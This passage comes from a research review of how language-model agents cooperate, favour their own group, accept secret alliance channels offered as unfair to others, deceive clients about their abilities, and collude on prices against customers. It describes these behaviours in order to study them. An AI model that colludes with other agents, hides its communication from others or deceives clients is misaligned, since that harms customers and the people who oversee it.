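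Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs of such mixed groups and then calculated which models would spread if agents copied more successful ones. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, the selected groups would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random. When the population had 30 agents who met in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at 50% and 90% risk but still favoured Qwen at 10%.

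An agent that spoils its own group's result looks successful only if nobody compares it with agents in other groups. A developer who replaces the weakest member of each team compares agents only with their teammates, while one who ranks agents across many teams also compares them with agents in other groups. The switch to Gemini already occurred at seven or eight agents. However, Huynh and colleagues found that the winners could change when selection was weak or when they removed one of the five models, so the result may not carry over to other sets of models.

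### Universal, reciprocal and family morality

In the games so far, agents choose between helping everyone in the group and helping nobody. *Why Are We Moral* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lets agents choose whom to help. The agents run on GPT-5-mini and play prehistoric hunter-gatherers. They collect plants, hunt together, share food, talk and have children, and they can rob and fight one another. A prompt gives each agent one of four moral types. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who show similar concern for others, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents about themselves. Children always inherit their parents' type.

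Each run starts with two agents of each type. The table shows, for each type, the number of runs in which at least one agent was still alive after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

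Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival, and that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others. The selfish agents did poorly, which supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is thin. Universal agents survived in every run with hidden types, but reciprocal agents did better when there was less time to talk. Each setting had only four runs, so a difference of one run means little.

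The finding that family morality succeeds under easy conditions has better support, because kin-focused agents also did best in most runs with two other models. These agents accepted help from universal agents on group hunts and spent their own surplus on their children. Ethnocentrics gained from humanitarians in a similar way in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation. Hiding agents' types hurt reciprocal agents, who sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones, but it didn't hurt universal agents, who don't need to know other agents' types.

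No group replaces another in this simulation, so any advantage for a moral type comes from the survival and reproduction of individuals. But when food was scarce, selfish agents attacked other selfish agents as competitors, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish agents preemptively.

### Teams told to beat each other

Efferson and colleagues argued in earlier work on human groups that competition between groups supports cooperation when people also interact repeatedly. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) looked for the same effect in agents playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. In the first, there were no teams, and each agent aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, agents were split into two teams of three, played only against the other team, and aimed for the highest team score. In the third, they played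 against both teammates and rivals and aimed for the highest personal and team scores. The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative.

| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts. But the increase came mainly from matches between teammates, which made up 6 of the 15 matches in that condition and were absent from the second condition. If Phi4 agents cooperated with rivals no more often than before, a rate of 88% with teammates would produce the overall 43%, assuming matches of equal length.

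Tonini and Galke also looked at first moves, which agents made without knowing who the opponent was. Qwen3 and Phi4 again cooperated most in the combined condition. Two of an agent's five opponents in that condition were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent was partly a bet on meeting one. In the condition with rivals only, agents never met teammates. The higher cooperation in the combined condition is therefore not necessarily a sign of greater generosity towards strangers.

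The prompts may explain the pattern without any effect of rivalry. Two teammates who both cooperate earn 6 points between them, more than with any other pair of moves, so an agent maximizing its team's score should cooperate with teammates. Against a rival, defecting always earns the team more in that round. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito showed no clear pattern because it understood the game less well. They did not copy or eliminate agents after a tournament, so the experiment shows how agents respond to instructions about teams, not what selection on teams would produce.

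*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, directly compares selection on individuals with selection on groups. According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals and stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. This agrees with the Price equation and with Muir's results for hens.

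### No customer and no inspector

In the donor game and the games that Willis and Huynh used, moves affect only the players, and each player's losses count in that player's own score, so the agents' cooperation harms nobody outside the game. Zhou's hunter-gatherers and Tonini and Galke's teams can hurt others, but only rivals in the same contest, like the losing groups in Choi and Bowles's simulation. These designs also have no overseer whom agents could deceive, because the experimenters' software records every move and calculates every payoff.

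High cooperation in these experiments therefore can't show whether the same agents would refuse to collude. If the extra units in the donor game came out of a customer's account, the same agents would survive, unless they noticed the customer and gave less. Vallinder and Hughes write that they would not want agents of different firms to manipulate prices together, but they leave open how to get agents that cooperate when this benefits society and refuse to collude against people's interests.

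Letting agents write their own rules would not give the customer a say in them. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose norms in plain language and adopt one by vote, but other people affected by the norm can't vote. The norm then guides both the agents' later decisions and whom they punish.

One experiment comes close to having an outsider, although its agents never interact. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Agents started with 1,000 units, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced the bankrupt one, using a modified copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.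 In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, while in the other, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid 1 unit for each token, the small piece of text in which models write.

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when mistakes were expensive, but fell from 37% to 10% when text was expensive, because agents that showed their working went bankrupt. With expensive text, an agent using the initial average of 309 tokens per problem loses 209 units per round and lasts about five rounds. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over, and in eight of ten runs every surviving prompt descended from a single founder. Anyone who needed correct answers would have been an outsider in this market, because their losses did not affect any agent's balance.

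Pilgrim and colleagues also ran the control that the donor game lacked. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with modified copies of randomly chosen others. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% instead of collapsing, though the rise could be chance. Selection therefore caused the collapse, rather than a bias in how the model rewrites prompts. The agents could not have planned the collapse, because they never learned how the market paid them or how well they had done.

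Pilgrim and colleagues describe a related 2026 study by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent adapted individually and lied for its own benefit, so the study shows agents deceiving clients, but not for the benefit of a team.

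## Language models that favour their own group without being selected for it

Researchers need to know how agents behave without selection before they can conclude that selection made them collude. Language models may favour their own group before any developer copies or retrains them for doing so, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people taking sides. Several experiments in 2026 measured this starting point by sorting agents into groups or offering them secret alliances, without keeping or replacing agents according to a group's score.

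### Group names and shared history

Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided people into meaningless groups and asked them to share out rewards, and they favoured their own group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran a version of this experiment with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the core version, eight agents form two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log records who gave what to whom. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions, each on how to allocate another ten points. Favouritism is the number of points the agent gives the insider minus the number it gives the outsider.

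Chen compared decisions with and without the log, and with and without a stake (the option to keep points). In the table, the label effect is the favouritism that group names produce without a log, and the history effect is the extra favouritism that the log produces.

| Model | Label, no stake | Label, stake | History, no stake | History, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
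| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When giving was free, a group label alone produced strong favouritism in most models. When the models had a stake in the outcome, the median effect of the label fell from about 6 points to about 2 in the twelve OpenAI models that showed this effect. Chen concludes that the effect was large in earlier studies mostly because giving was free in their tasks.

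Part of that fall occurs because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide unequally. In one check, agents with a stake kept about 4 points and favoured insiders by about 2.6. With 6 points to divide instead of 10, a difference of 6.2 would shrink to 3.7 even if the bias stayed the same. The log also led most models to give away more points, which enlarges the history effect in the same way.

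Invented logs avoid this problem because they can change the direction of the favouritism as well as its size. The next table shows favouritism after agents read four such logs, with a stake and with the candidates' group labels hidden. In the last log, groups favour themselves, but the particular insider has been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider has been generous.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
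|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Chen proposes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do, and that stronger models make exceptions for individuals with a different record. Reciprocity could also explain much of this table, since an agent whose group favours itself has received more from insiders, but it can't explain why, after real rounds of play, thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models also favoured strangers who only shared their group's label. When Chen hid the labels and gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in fourteen of the fifteen.

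In live games, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Every copy began by splitting evenly, so none of them saw favouritism. After reading a log in which other agents favoured their own groups, it favoured its own too. An agent that passes a fairness test alone or among copies of itself may therefore still start favouring its own group if its teammates do.

Agents also followed their group's attitude to misconduct. When the log showed a member cheating, at least 96% of agents on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. This is probably a greater concern for an overseer than unequal gifts of points, because a tolerant group can discourage its members from objecting.

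### When the outsiders are human

Overseers and customers are often human, so it matters whether agents treat people as another group. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), using 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, an insider and an outsider. Option 7 treated both equally, and lower numbers favoured the insider. The table shows the average choice when the outsider lost roughly twice as much as the insider gained, the same amount, or half as much.

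| Outsider's loss per point gained | Insider and agent outsider | Insider and human outsider | Two insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.78 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 | 6.84 |
| About ½ | 2.84 | 6.95 | 6.78 |

In the middle row, option 7 gives both recipients 12 points, while option 4 gives the insider 15 and the outsider 9. So agents moved about 3 points from an outsider to an insider when the outsider was another agent, and almost none when the prompt described the outsider as human. The bias against other agents grew over repeated trials, while choices involving humans settled near the middle.

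Every option that helped the insider also hurt the outsider, so the task can't separate favouritism from hostility. The same problem arises in experiments with people.

The agents treated humans fairly only when they believed the humans were real. When Wang and colleagues tampered with the agents' stored beliefs to make them doubt this, the bias returned in all three versions of the task. The average choice fell to between 6.5 and 2.2, depending on the payoffs and the form of tampering. At the lower end, agents treated supposed humans at least as badly as they had treated other agents.

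Wang and colleagues think that models absorb favouritism from human data and separately learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which they apply only when they believe a human is present. The results fit this explanation, but they come from one small, older model in a task where the agent lost nothing by giving. In Chen's experiment, the same model's label effect fell from 2.7 points to 1.5 when it had a stake. Nobody yet knows whether agents would still treat humans fairly if they lost something by doing so.

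Group membership can also affect whom an agent believes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans. The rates for humans and unlabelled participants were not reliably different. Arbitrary colour labels had a larger effect. Models followed 16.4% of wrong majorities from their own colour group and 4.2% of those from the other.

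An outside checker may not correct a group's mistakes. When a single outsider gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%, averaged over three kinds of label. The increase was smallest when the outsider was human. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) describes a similar risk, that agents with similar personas may adopt one another's views and discount accurate information from others.

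Small biases of this kind could add up in a large population. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 simple learning agents that adjust both their opinions and their trust in one another as they talk. Without group bias, the population still split into two camps, but these were unrelated to the group labels. When enough agents gave extra credence to speakers with their own label, trust came to divide along the labels, and at some levels of bias opinions did too. The agents do not reproduce or earn scores, so the model involves no selection. An audit of one agent could detect its bias, but would not show which of these states a population will reach.

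### The offer of a secret alliance

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested more directly for collusion, which requires more than favouritism, by offering competing agents a way to form a secret alliance. The agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and announce what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. A player who loses a challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and can freeze one another for five steps.

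One agent received an offer of either a private message channel or private strategic hints, to share with a partner of its choice. The offer promised the pair much higher scores and included the sentence "This tool is unfair to other players." The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. To interpret these choices, Zeng and Rudzicz also offered analysis and guidance tools that were open to every player, and they repeated both kinds of offer in neutral wording. In the neutral offer of a secret tool, they removed the word "unfair" and the references to fighting other players, but still told the model that the others didn't know about the tool. In cells with two figures, the first is for the channel or the analysis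 tool and the second is for the hints or the guidance tool.

| Offer | Other models | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tools, described as unfair | 98–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Open tools, described as fair | 95–100% | 100% | 0% |
| Secret tools, neutral wording | 100% | 58%, 90% | 100%, 49% |
| Open tools, neutral wording | 100% (six models) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 37% |

The ten accepting models accepted nearly everything they were offered, so their acceptance shows that the warning did not deter them, not that they were seeking an unfair advantage. Qwen2.5-72B did distinguish fair tools from unfair ones when the offer stated the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both kinds, so it may not have refused the secret tools because they were unfair.

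With neutral wording, both models accepted secret tools more often than open ones, which suggests that they weren't simply accepting any polite offer. The comparison is imperfect because the open tools gave advice rather than a way to talk to another player. A message channel open to all four players would have been a closer match.

Newer models were more selective, but their choices still depended on how the offer was worded. All four newer models tested accepted the channel every time when the offer was neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the openly unfair channel in 6% of trials and the hints in 68%. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the openly unfair channel and never the hints, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused both.

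Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small open-weight models play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, allies with a private channel challenged 31% of claims instead of 98%, and their average score per game rose from 10.3 to 31.8. The other players scored about the same as before (3.0 and 3.1). In Cleanup, the other players' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3, and the allies did not gain, going from 6.8 to 5.9.

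It is less clear how freely the agents chose to behave this way. In the hints, they were told never to challenge their partner. The invitation to join a hint alliance included a request for the same commitment and a promise that the alliance would ensure the partner's "source code survives". The first agent's decision to accept is better evidence of willingness, because the offer it received contained no such demand or promise.

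### Imitation, wording and payoffs

Imitation of human text is a natural explanation for the label effect. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) had already reported human-like favouritism in models' output. But Chen's agents favoured outsiders after watching their own group do so, which they would not have done if they were only repeating the textbook finding that people favour their own group. They could still have been imitating human text in a broader sense, because it also describes many people who go along with their group.

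GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no label effect, although they presumably learned from similar text to the others. So later training can probably weaken the habit. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different text, which none of these experiments did.

Wording affects the results, but more in some models than in others. When Chen deleted the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to 25%. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed GPT-4.1 mini's history effect, but nine stronger models kept an effect of more than 2 points under every wording. In the alliance experiment, some agents might have accepted because the game's designer made the offer. Most models still accepted when Zeng and Rudzicz removed the designer from the offer, although GPT-4.1's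 acceptance of the channel fell to 52%.

Reasoning about payoffs is a better explanation for the alliances than for the sharing of points. In a sample of 40 explanations from GPT-4.1, all mentioned winning or survival and 36 acknowledged the unfairness. Removing the instruction to maximize survival and points from the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models' answers did not change.

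In Chen's final decisions, by contrast, an agent that cared only about points would have kept all ten, unless it expected others to repay it later. Most models kept fewer than three when they had a log to read. Soffer and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step cut agreement with unlabelled wrong majorities from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed most of the effect of group labels, so explicit reasoning reduced favouritism in that task.

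### Why collusion does not prove group selection

These experiments used models that were already trained, so whatever made the agents favour their own group was there before the experiments began. Developers may have trained some of the newest commercial models on team results, but that is unlikely to explain the behaviour of the small open models of 2024, which accepted every openly unfair offer. If a developer selects teams by their scores and later finds them colluding, the same agents might have colluded before any selection.

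Selection might have little effect on a trait that nearly all agents already have, because the selection term in the Price equation shrinks as the trait's variance does. If 98% of agents already accept secret alliances, the variance is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, compared with 0.25 when half of them do. In the 98% case, selection can raise acceptance by at most two percentage points, however well the alliances perform, and only if the differences between agents carry over to their copies.

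Selection has more room to increase collusion where models mostly refuse to collude, and it may not need to change the models to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never accepting the secret channel to always accepting it when the channel's description changed. A developer who copies the prompts of the best-scoring teams could spread neutral descriptions of harmful tools. Copying a winning team's logs could have a similar effect, because newcomers would read how the team treated outsiders and do the same.

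To show that group selection caused collusion, a researcher would have to start several populations from the same model and prompts, then copy teams by score in some and at random in others. Pilgrim and colleagues used random copying as a control in their market experiment. A third set of populations, in which agents survive on their individual scores, would show whether it matters that selection uses the group's score. The evidence for group selection would be the difference between the sets in how much collusion grew, not the amount of collusion at the end.

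## Pricing agents that keep prices high at the customers' expense

Retailers and airlines increasingly let software set their prices, and this software can learn to keep prices high. The customers are the outsiders here, and what they overpay raises the sellers' scores. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. The programs don't need an offer or a secret channel like those in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, because each program can see what the others charge.

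### Two sellers and a hundred customers

Most of this research uses a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 each. Suppose 100 potential customers arrive every round and either buy from one of the sellers or buy nothing. The share who buy from seller $i$ at price $p_i$ is

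$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_A)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_B)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing, and the 0.25 sets how readily customers switch when prices differ. The table gives the results for three pairs of prices.

| Prices | A's profit | B's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.2 | $22.2 | 94 |
| Both charge $1.93 | $33.7 | $33.7 | 73 |
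| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.93 | $41.3 | $19.8 | 84 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.93, which gives the highest joint profit. But if B charges $1.93, A does best by undercutting at $1.66, which earns it an extra $7.6 that round.

Punishment can remove this temptation. Suppose B responds by charging $1.47 for one round. A's best reply is also $1.47, so A earns $22.2 that round instead of $33.7, a loss of $11.5. Undercutting is then a mistake for any seller that values the next round's profit at least 66% as much as the current round's. If the punishment lasts forever, 40% is enough.

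When both prices rise from $1.47 to $1.93, the sellers together gain about $23 per round and the customers lose about $39, including the losses of those who no longer buy. As in the first section's example, the outsiders lose more than the group gains.

Selection can push prices up or down. A seller that undercuts earns twice as much as its rival, so a contest within the market favours undercutting. In a contest between markets, the pair of sellers that charges $1.93 wins with a joint profit of $67, compared with $61 for a pair with one undercutter and $44 for a competitive pair.

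### From trial and error to language models

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program, which keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given the latest prices in the market. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and it corrects its estimates as profits come in. Although nobody told the programs to collude, they settled on prices well above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both returned to high prices over several rounds.

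Language models reached a similar result much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

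Fish and colleagues compared two prompts for pricing agents, with 21 runs of each. The first contained repeated instructions not to undermine profitability, and the second contained a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and brought profits close to the most the firms could earn together. A firm could easily write either prompt without ever thinking about collusion.

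To find out why the agents avoided cutting prices, Fish and colleagues replaced some of the agents' notes with a plan to avoid a price war. This raised prices by about 5% of the markup a single owner would charge. Concern about retaliation therefore had some effect, although only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. The main results held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

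Prices can stay high even when sellers don't punish rivals for undercutting them. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning sellers can get stuck at a high price because they never learn what undercutting would earn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level when one seller commits to a learning algorithm and the other chooses a good response to it, even if that response ignores the learner's moves. Customers pay too much in either case, but prices that are high only because nobody has tried undercutting could fall as soon as a rival tries it.

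### Anthropic's market with three to eight sellers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a more recent experiment. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In one version, the agents had a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

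In another version, Anthropic removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

The agreement on minimum prices is clearly collusion, but the price matching is harder to interpret. Anthropic's post doesn't report the price levels, the models or the number of runs. If the products were identical, competition would also bring all sellers to the same price, just above 10. Equal prices alone therefore don't show that the sellers colluded or that customers overpaid.

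Anthropic attributes the collusion to similarity because agents built on the same model tend to act alike and so may stop competing. Similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma described in the same post, the agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

Anthropic did not keep or copy agents according to their profits, so the pricing experiment shows what the agents did before any selection. The effect of selection would depend on whose profits it rewards. A firm may keep the program that earns it the most, an operator may tune several sellers' programs for their total profit, or a vendor may supply competing firms with one model and retrain it on all their results.

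### When each seller keeps its most profitable program

Firms that choose programs for their own profit may end up with competitive prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let two designers choose how fast their Q-learning programs learn, how often they experiment and how much weight they give to future profit. Each designer had 1,000 possible settings. Carissimo and colleagues simulated all one million pairs for 40,000 rounds each and found only one pair in which neither designer could earn more by switching. With that pair, prices fluctuated and stayed only slightly above the competitive level. They conclude that steady high prices require the designers to coordinate, and that regulators should treat such coordination as explicit collusion.

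In a second study, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found that high prices can survive such choices. They first trained 1,000 Q-learning programs in pairs and sorted them by how well they colluded and how well they resisted exploitation. Each seller then chose a type of program and a learning speed, and played against a program it had not trained with. Luo and colleagues looked for combinations in which neither seller could gain by choosing differently.

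They measured collusion by the share of the collusive gain that sellers obtained, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is half the maximum joint profit. In the example above, 50% would be about $28 each. When both sellers had costs of $1, the stable combinations produced about 50% to 70% of the gain after 10,000 rounds. When one seller's costs were $1 and the other's $0.80, collusion did not last, because the cheaper seller did better with a competitive program. Calvano and colleagues had found that sellers kept 75.9% of the gain even when one's costs were twice the other's, but both of their sellers used the same learning settings. Letting each seller choose a program for its own profit thus seems to have removed the collusion that occurred with identical settings.

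The two studies probably disagree because their markets and starting points differ. In Carissimo's market, the cheaper seller gets every customer, so undercutting is far more profitable than when products differ. Carissimo's programs also start untrained, so their mistakes while learning count against them, whereas Luo's programs finish training before the contest starts.

Luo and colleagues also compared six combinations of prompt and past record for agents running on GPT-5 mini. Two of the combinations were stable choices and came close to full collusion. In both, the agents had read records of earlier games against partners that cooperated but punished defection. Without a record, the same model usually charged the competitive price unless the game started with high prices. Giving a profitable agent's records to its successor could therefore pass on collusion, as with the logs that Chen's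 agents read. This result is less secure than the one for Q-learning because the language-model games had only 50 rounds and four possible prices.

Some economists doubt that firms would use Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) recounts an objection by Arnoud den Boer and colleagues that firms might abandon these programs if rivals could exploit them during training. Firms may still have other reasons to choose programs that keep prices high. In the model in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), firms choose how quickly their algorithms adapt. Faster adaptation is always better in some markets, but in others both firms earn more if their algorithms adapt more slowly. The paper warns regulators not to assume that learning will lead to competitive prices.

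### When one operator tunes both sellers

An operator that controls several sellers has no reason to let them undercut each other. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) studied this by giving two GPT-5.2 sellers the same extra instructions. After each round of four simulated markets, another model read both sellers' records and rewrote the instructions to raise the pair's total profit, which makes this group-level optimization. The rewriting model could not include particular prices or turn the instructions into a secret code.

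Prices stayed high and became steadier over three rounds of rewriting, and they were also high in four new markets. Total profit did not change significantly, but each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn if both charged the price that maximizes their joint profit, though the statistical support for this shift is modest (p = 0.03). The sellers already charged more than the competitive price before the first rewrite, so selection had little room to raise prices further.

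Some of the new instructions could help sustain high prices. The second version advised a seller to "ratchet" its prices upward when its competitor's prices rose. But the third version recommended charging somewhat less than the highest-priced seller, which a competitive seller might also do. Tian did not tune instructions for one seller's profit alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the joint score contributed.

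Simulations by Carissimo and colleagues show more clearly why joint tuning matters. The pairs with the highest joint profits combined a program that learned quickly and experimented often with one that learned slowly and rarely experimented. The slower program earned more, so the owner of the faster one would want to change its settings, but an operator who received both profits would not. The faster program resembles an altruist under group selection because it earns less than its partner in a pair that does well overall.

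### When rivals share a vendor

Competing firms may also buy pricing advice from the same vendor. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) describes a theoretical market in which two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or low price, and the vendor retrains the model on both sellers' results.

Suppose two sellers each earn 3 when both charge a high price and 2 when both charge a low price. If their prices differ, the high-priced seller earns 1.5 and the low-priced one earns 3.5. Whatever the rival charges, a seller earns 0.5 less by choosing the high price over the low one, and the rival earns 1.5 more. Two independent sellers should therefore both charge the low price.

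The calculation changes when the sellers' advice comes from one model. Suppose the model favours high prices in half of all rounds and low prices in the other half, and each seller separately receives the favoured advice 90% of the time. The sellers then get the same advice in 82% of rounds, so a seller told to price high usually has a high-priced rival. High prices earn 2.73 on average and low prices 2.27, so retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often. If sellers receive the favoured advice only 70% of the time, low prices earn more, at 2.63 compared with 2.37.

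Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Relatedness here is the correlation between the two sellers' prices, which is 0.64 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. The results, 0.64 × 1.5 − 0.5 = +0.46 and 0.16 × 1.5 − 0.5 = −0.26, equal the differences in average profit. Rivals that share a vendor can therefore be relatives in Gardner's statistical sense, and selection can favour cooperation between them even if each seeks only its own profit.

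Cao and Hu show that when advice is consistent enough, high and low prices can both be stable, and the model's initial preference affects which one results. If the initial preference for high prices is strong enough, retraining on larger batches of data makes collusion more likely, because chance results are less likely to push prices back down. Firms that turn off randomness to get reliable advice would also unintentionally make collusion more likely.

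This is a theory about a vendor that retrains its model on sellers' profits, and it assumes that sellers always follow the model's advice. It isn't evidence that any vendor's model has learned to raise prices this way. Fish and colleagues excluded their agents' queries from training, so the high prices in their experiment had another cause.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, as Cao and Hu report. Margins did not rise when only one adopted it.

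One would expect this result if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should also have benefited. However, the researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They also could not see what the programs had learned or whether the two stations used the same vendor. The study supports the claim that pricing software can raise prices outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show which kind of selection was responsible.

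### Long training, few sellers and identical programs

Critics object that many demonstrations of algorithmic collusion rely on conditions that real markets rarely meet, such as very long training. This objection is strong for Q-learning. Luo and colleagues report that Calvano's programs took around 1.5 million rounds to converge. That would take more than 40 years at one price change every 15 minutes, the rate they give for Amazon. Firms could train the programs in simulations first, but the programs would then face unfamiliar rivals. The objection is much weaker for language models, since Fish's agents needed no training in the market and reached high prices within 300 rounds.

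The evidence is mixed on how the number of sellers and the differences between them affect collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open language model. Prompts told "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period, while prompts for "myopic" agents stressed immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
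|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |

Collusion among these agents was strongest with three sellers and had almost disappeared with five. More sellers make undercutting more tempting, because an undercutter can take customers from several rivals at once. But four sellers can still keep prices high if they use other models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-agent markets for 200 rounds, 20 times for each combination of models. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 obtained 79% of the collusive gain, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite obtained 72%, and a DeepSeek model obtained only 24%.

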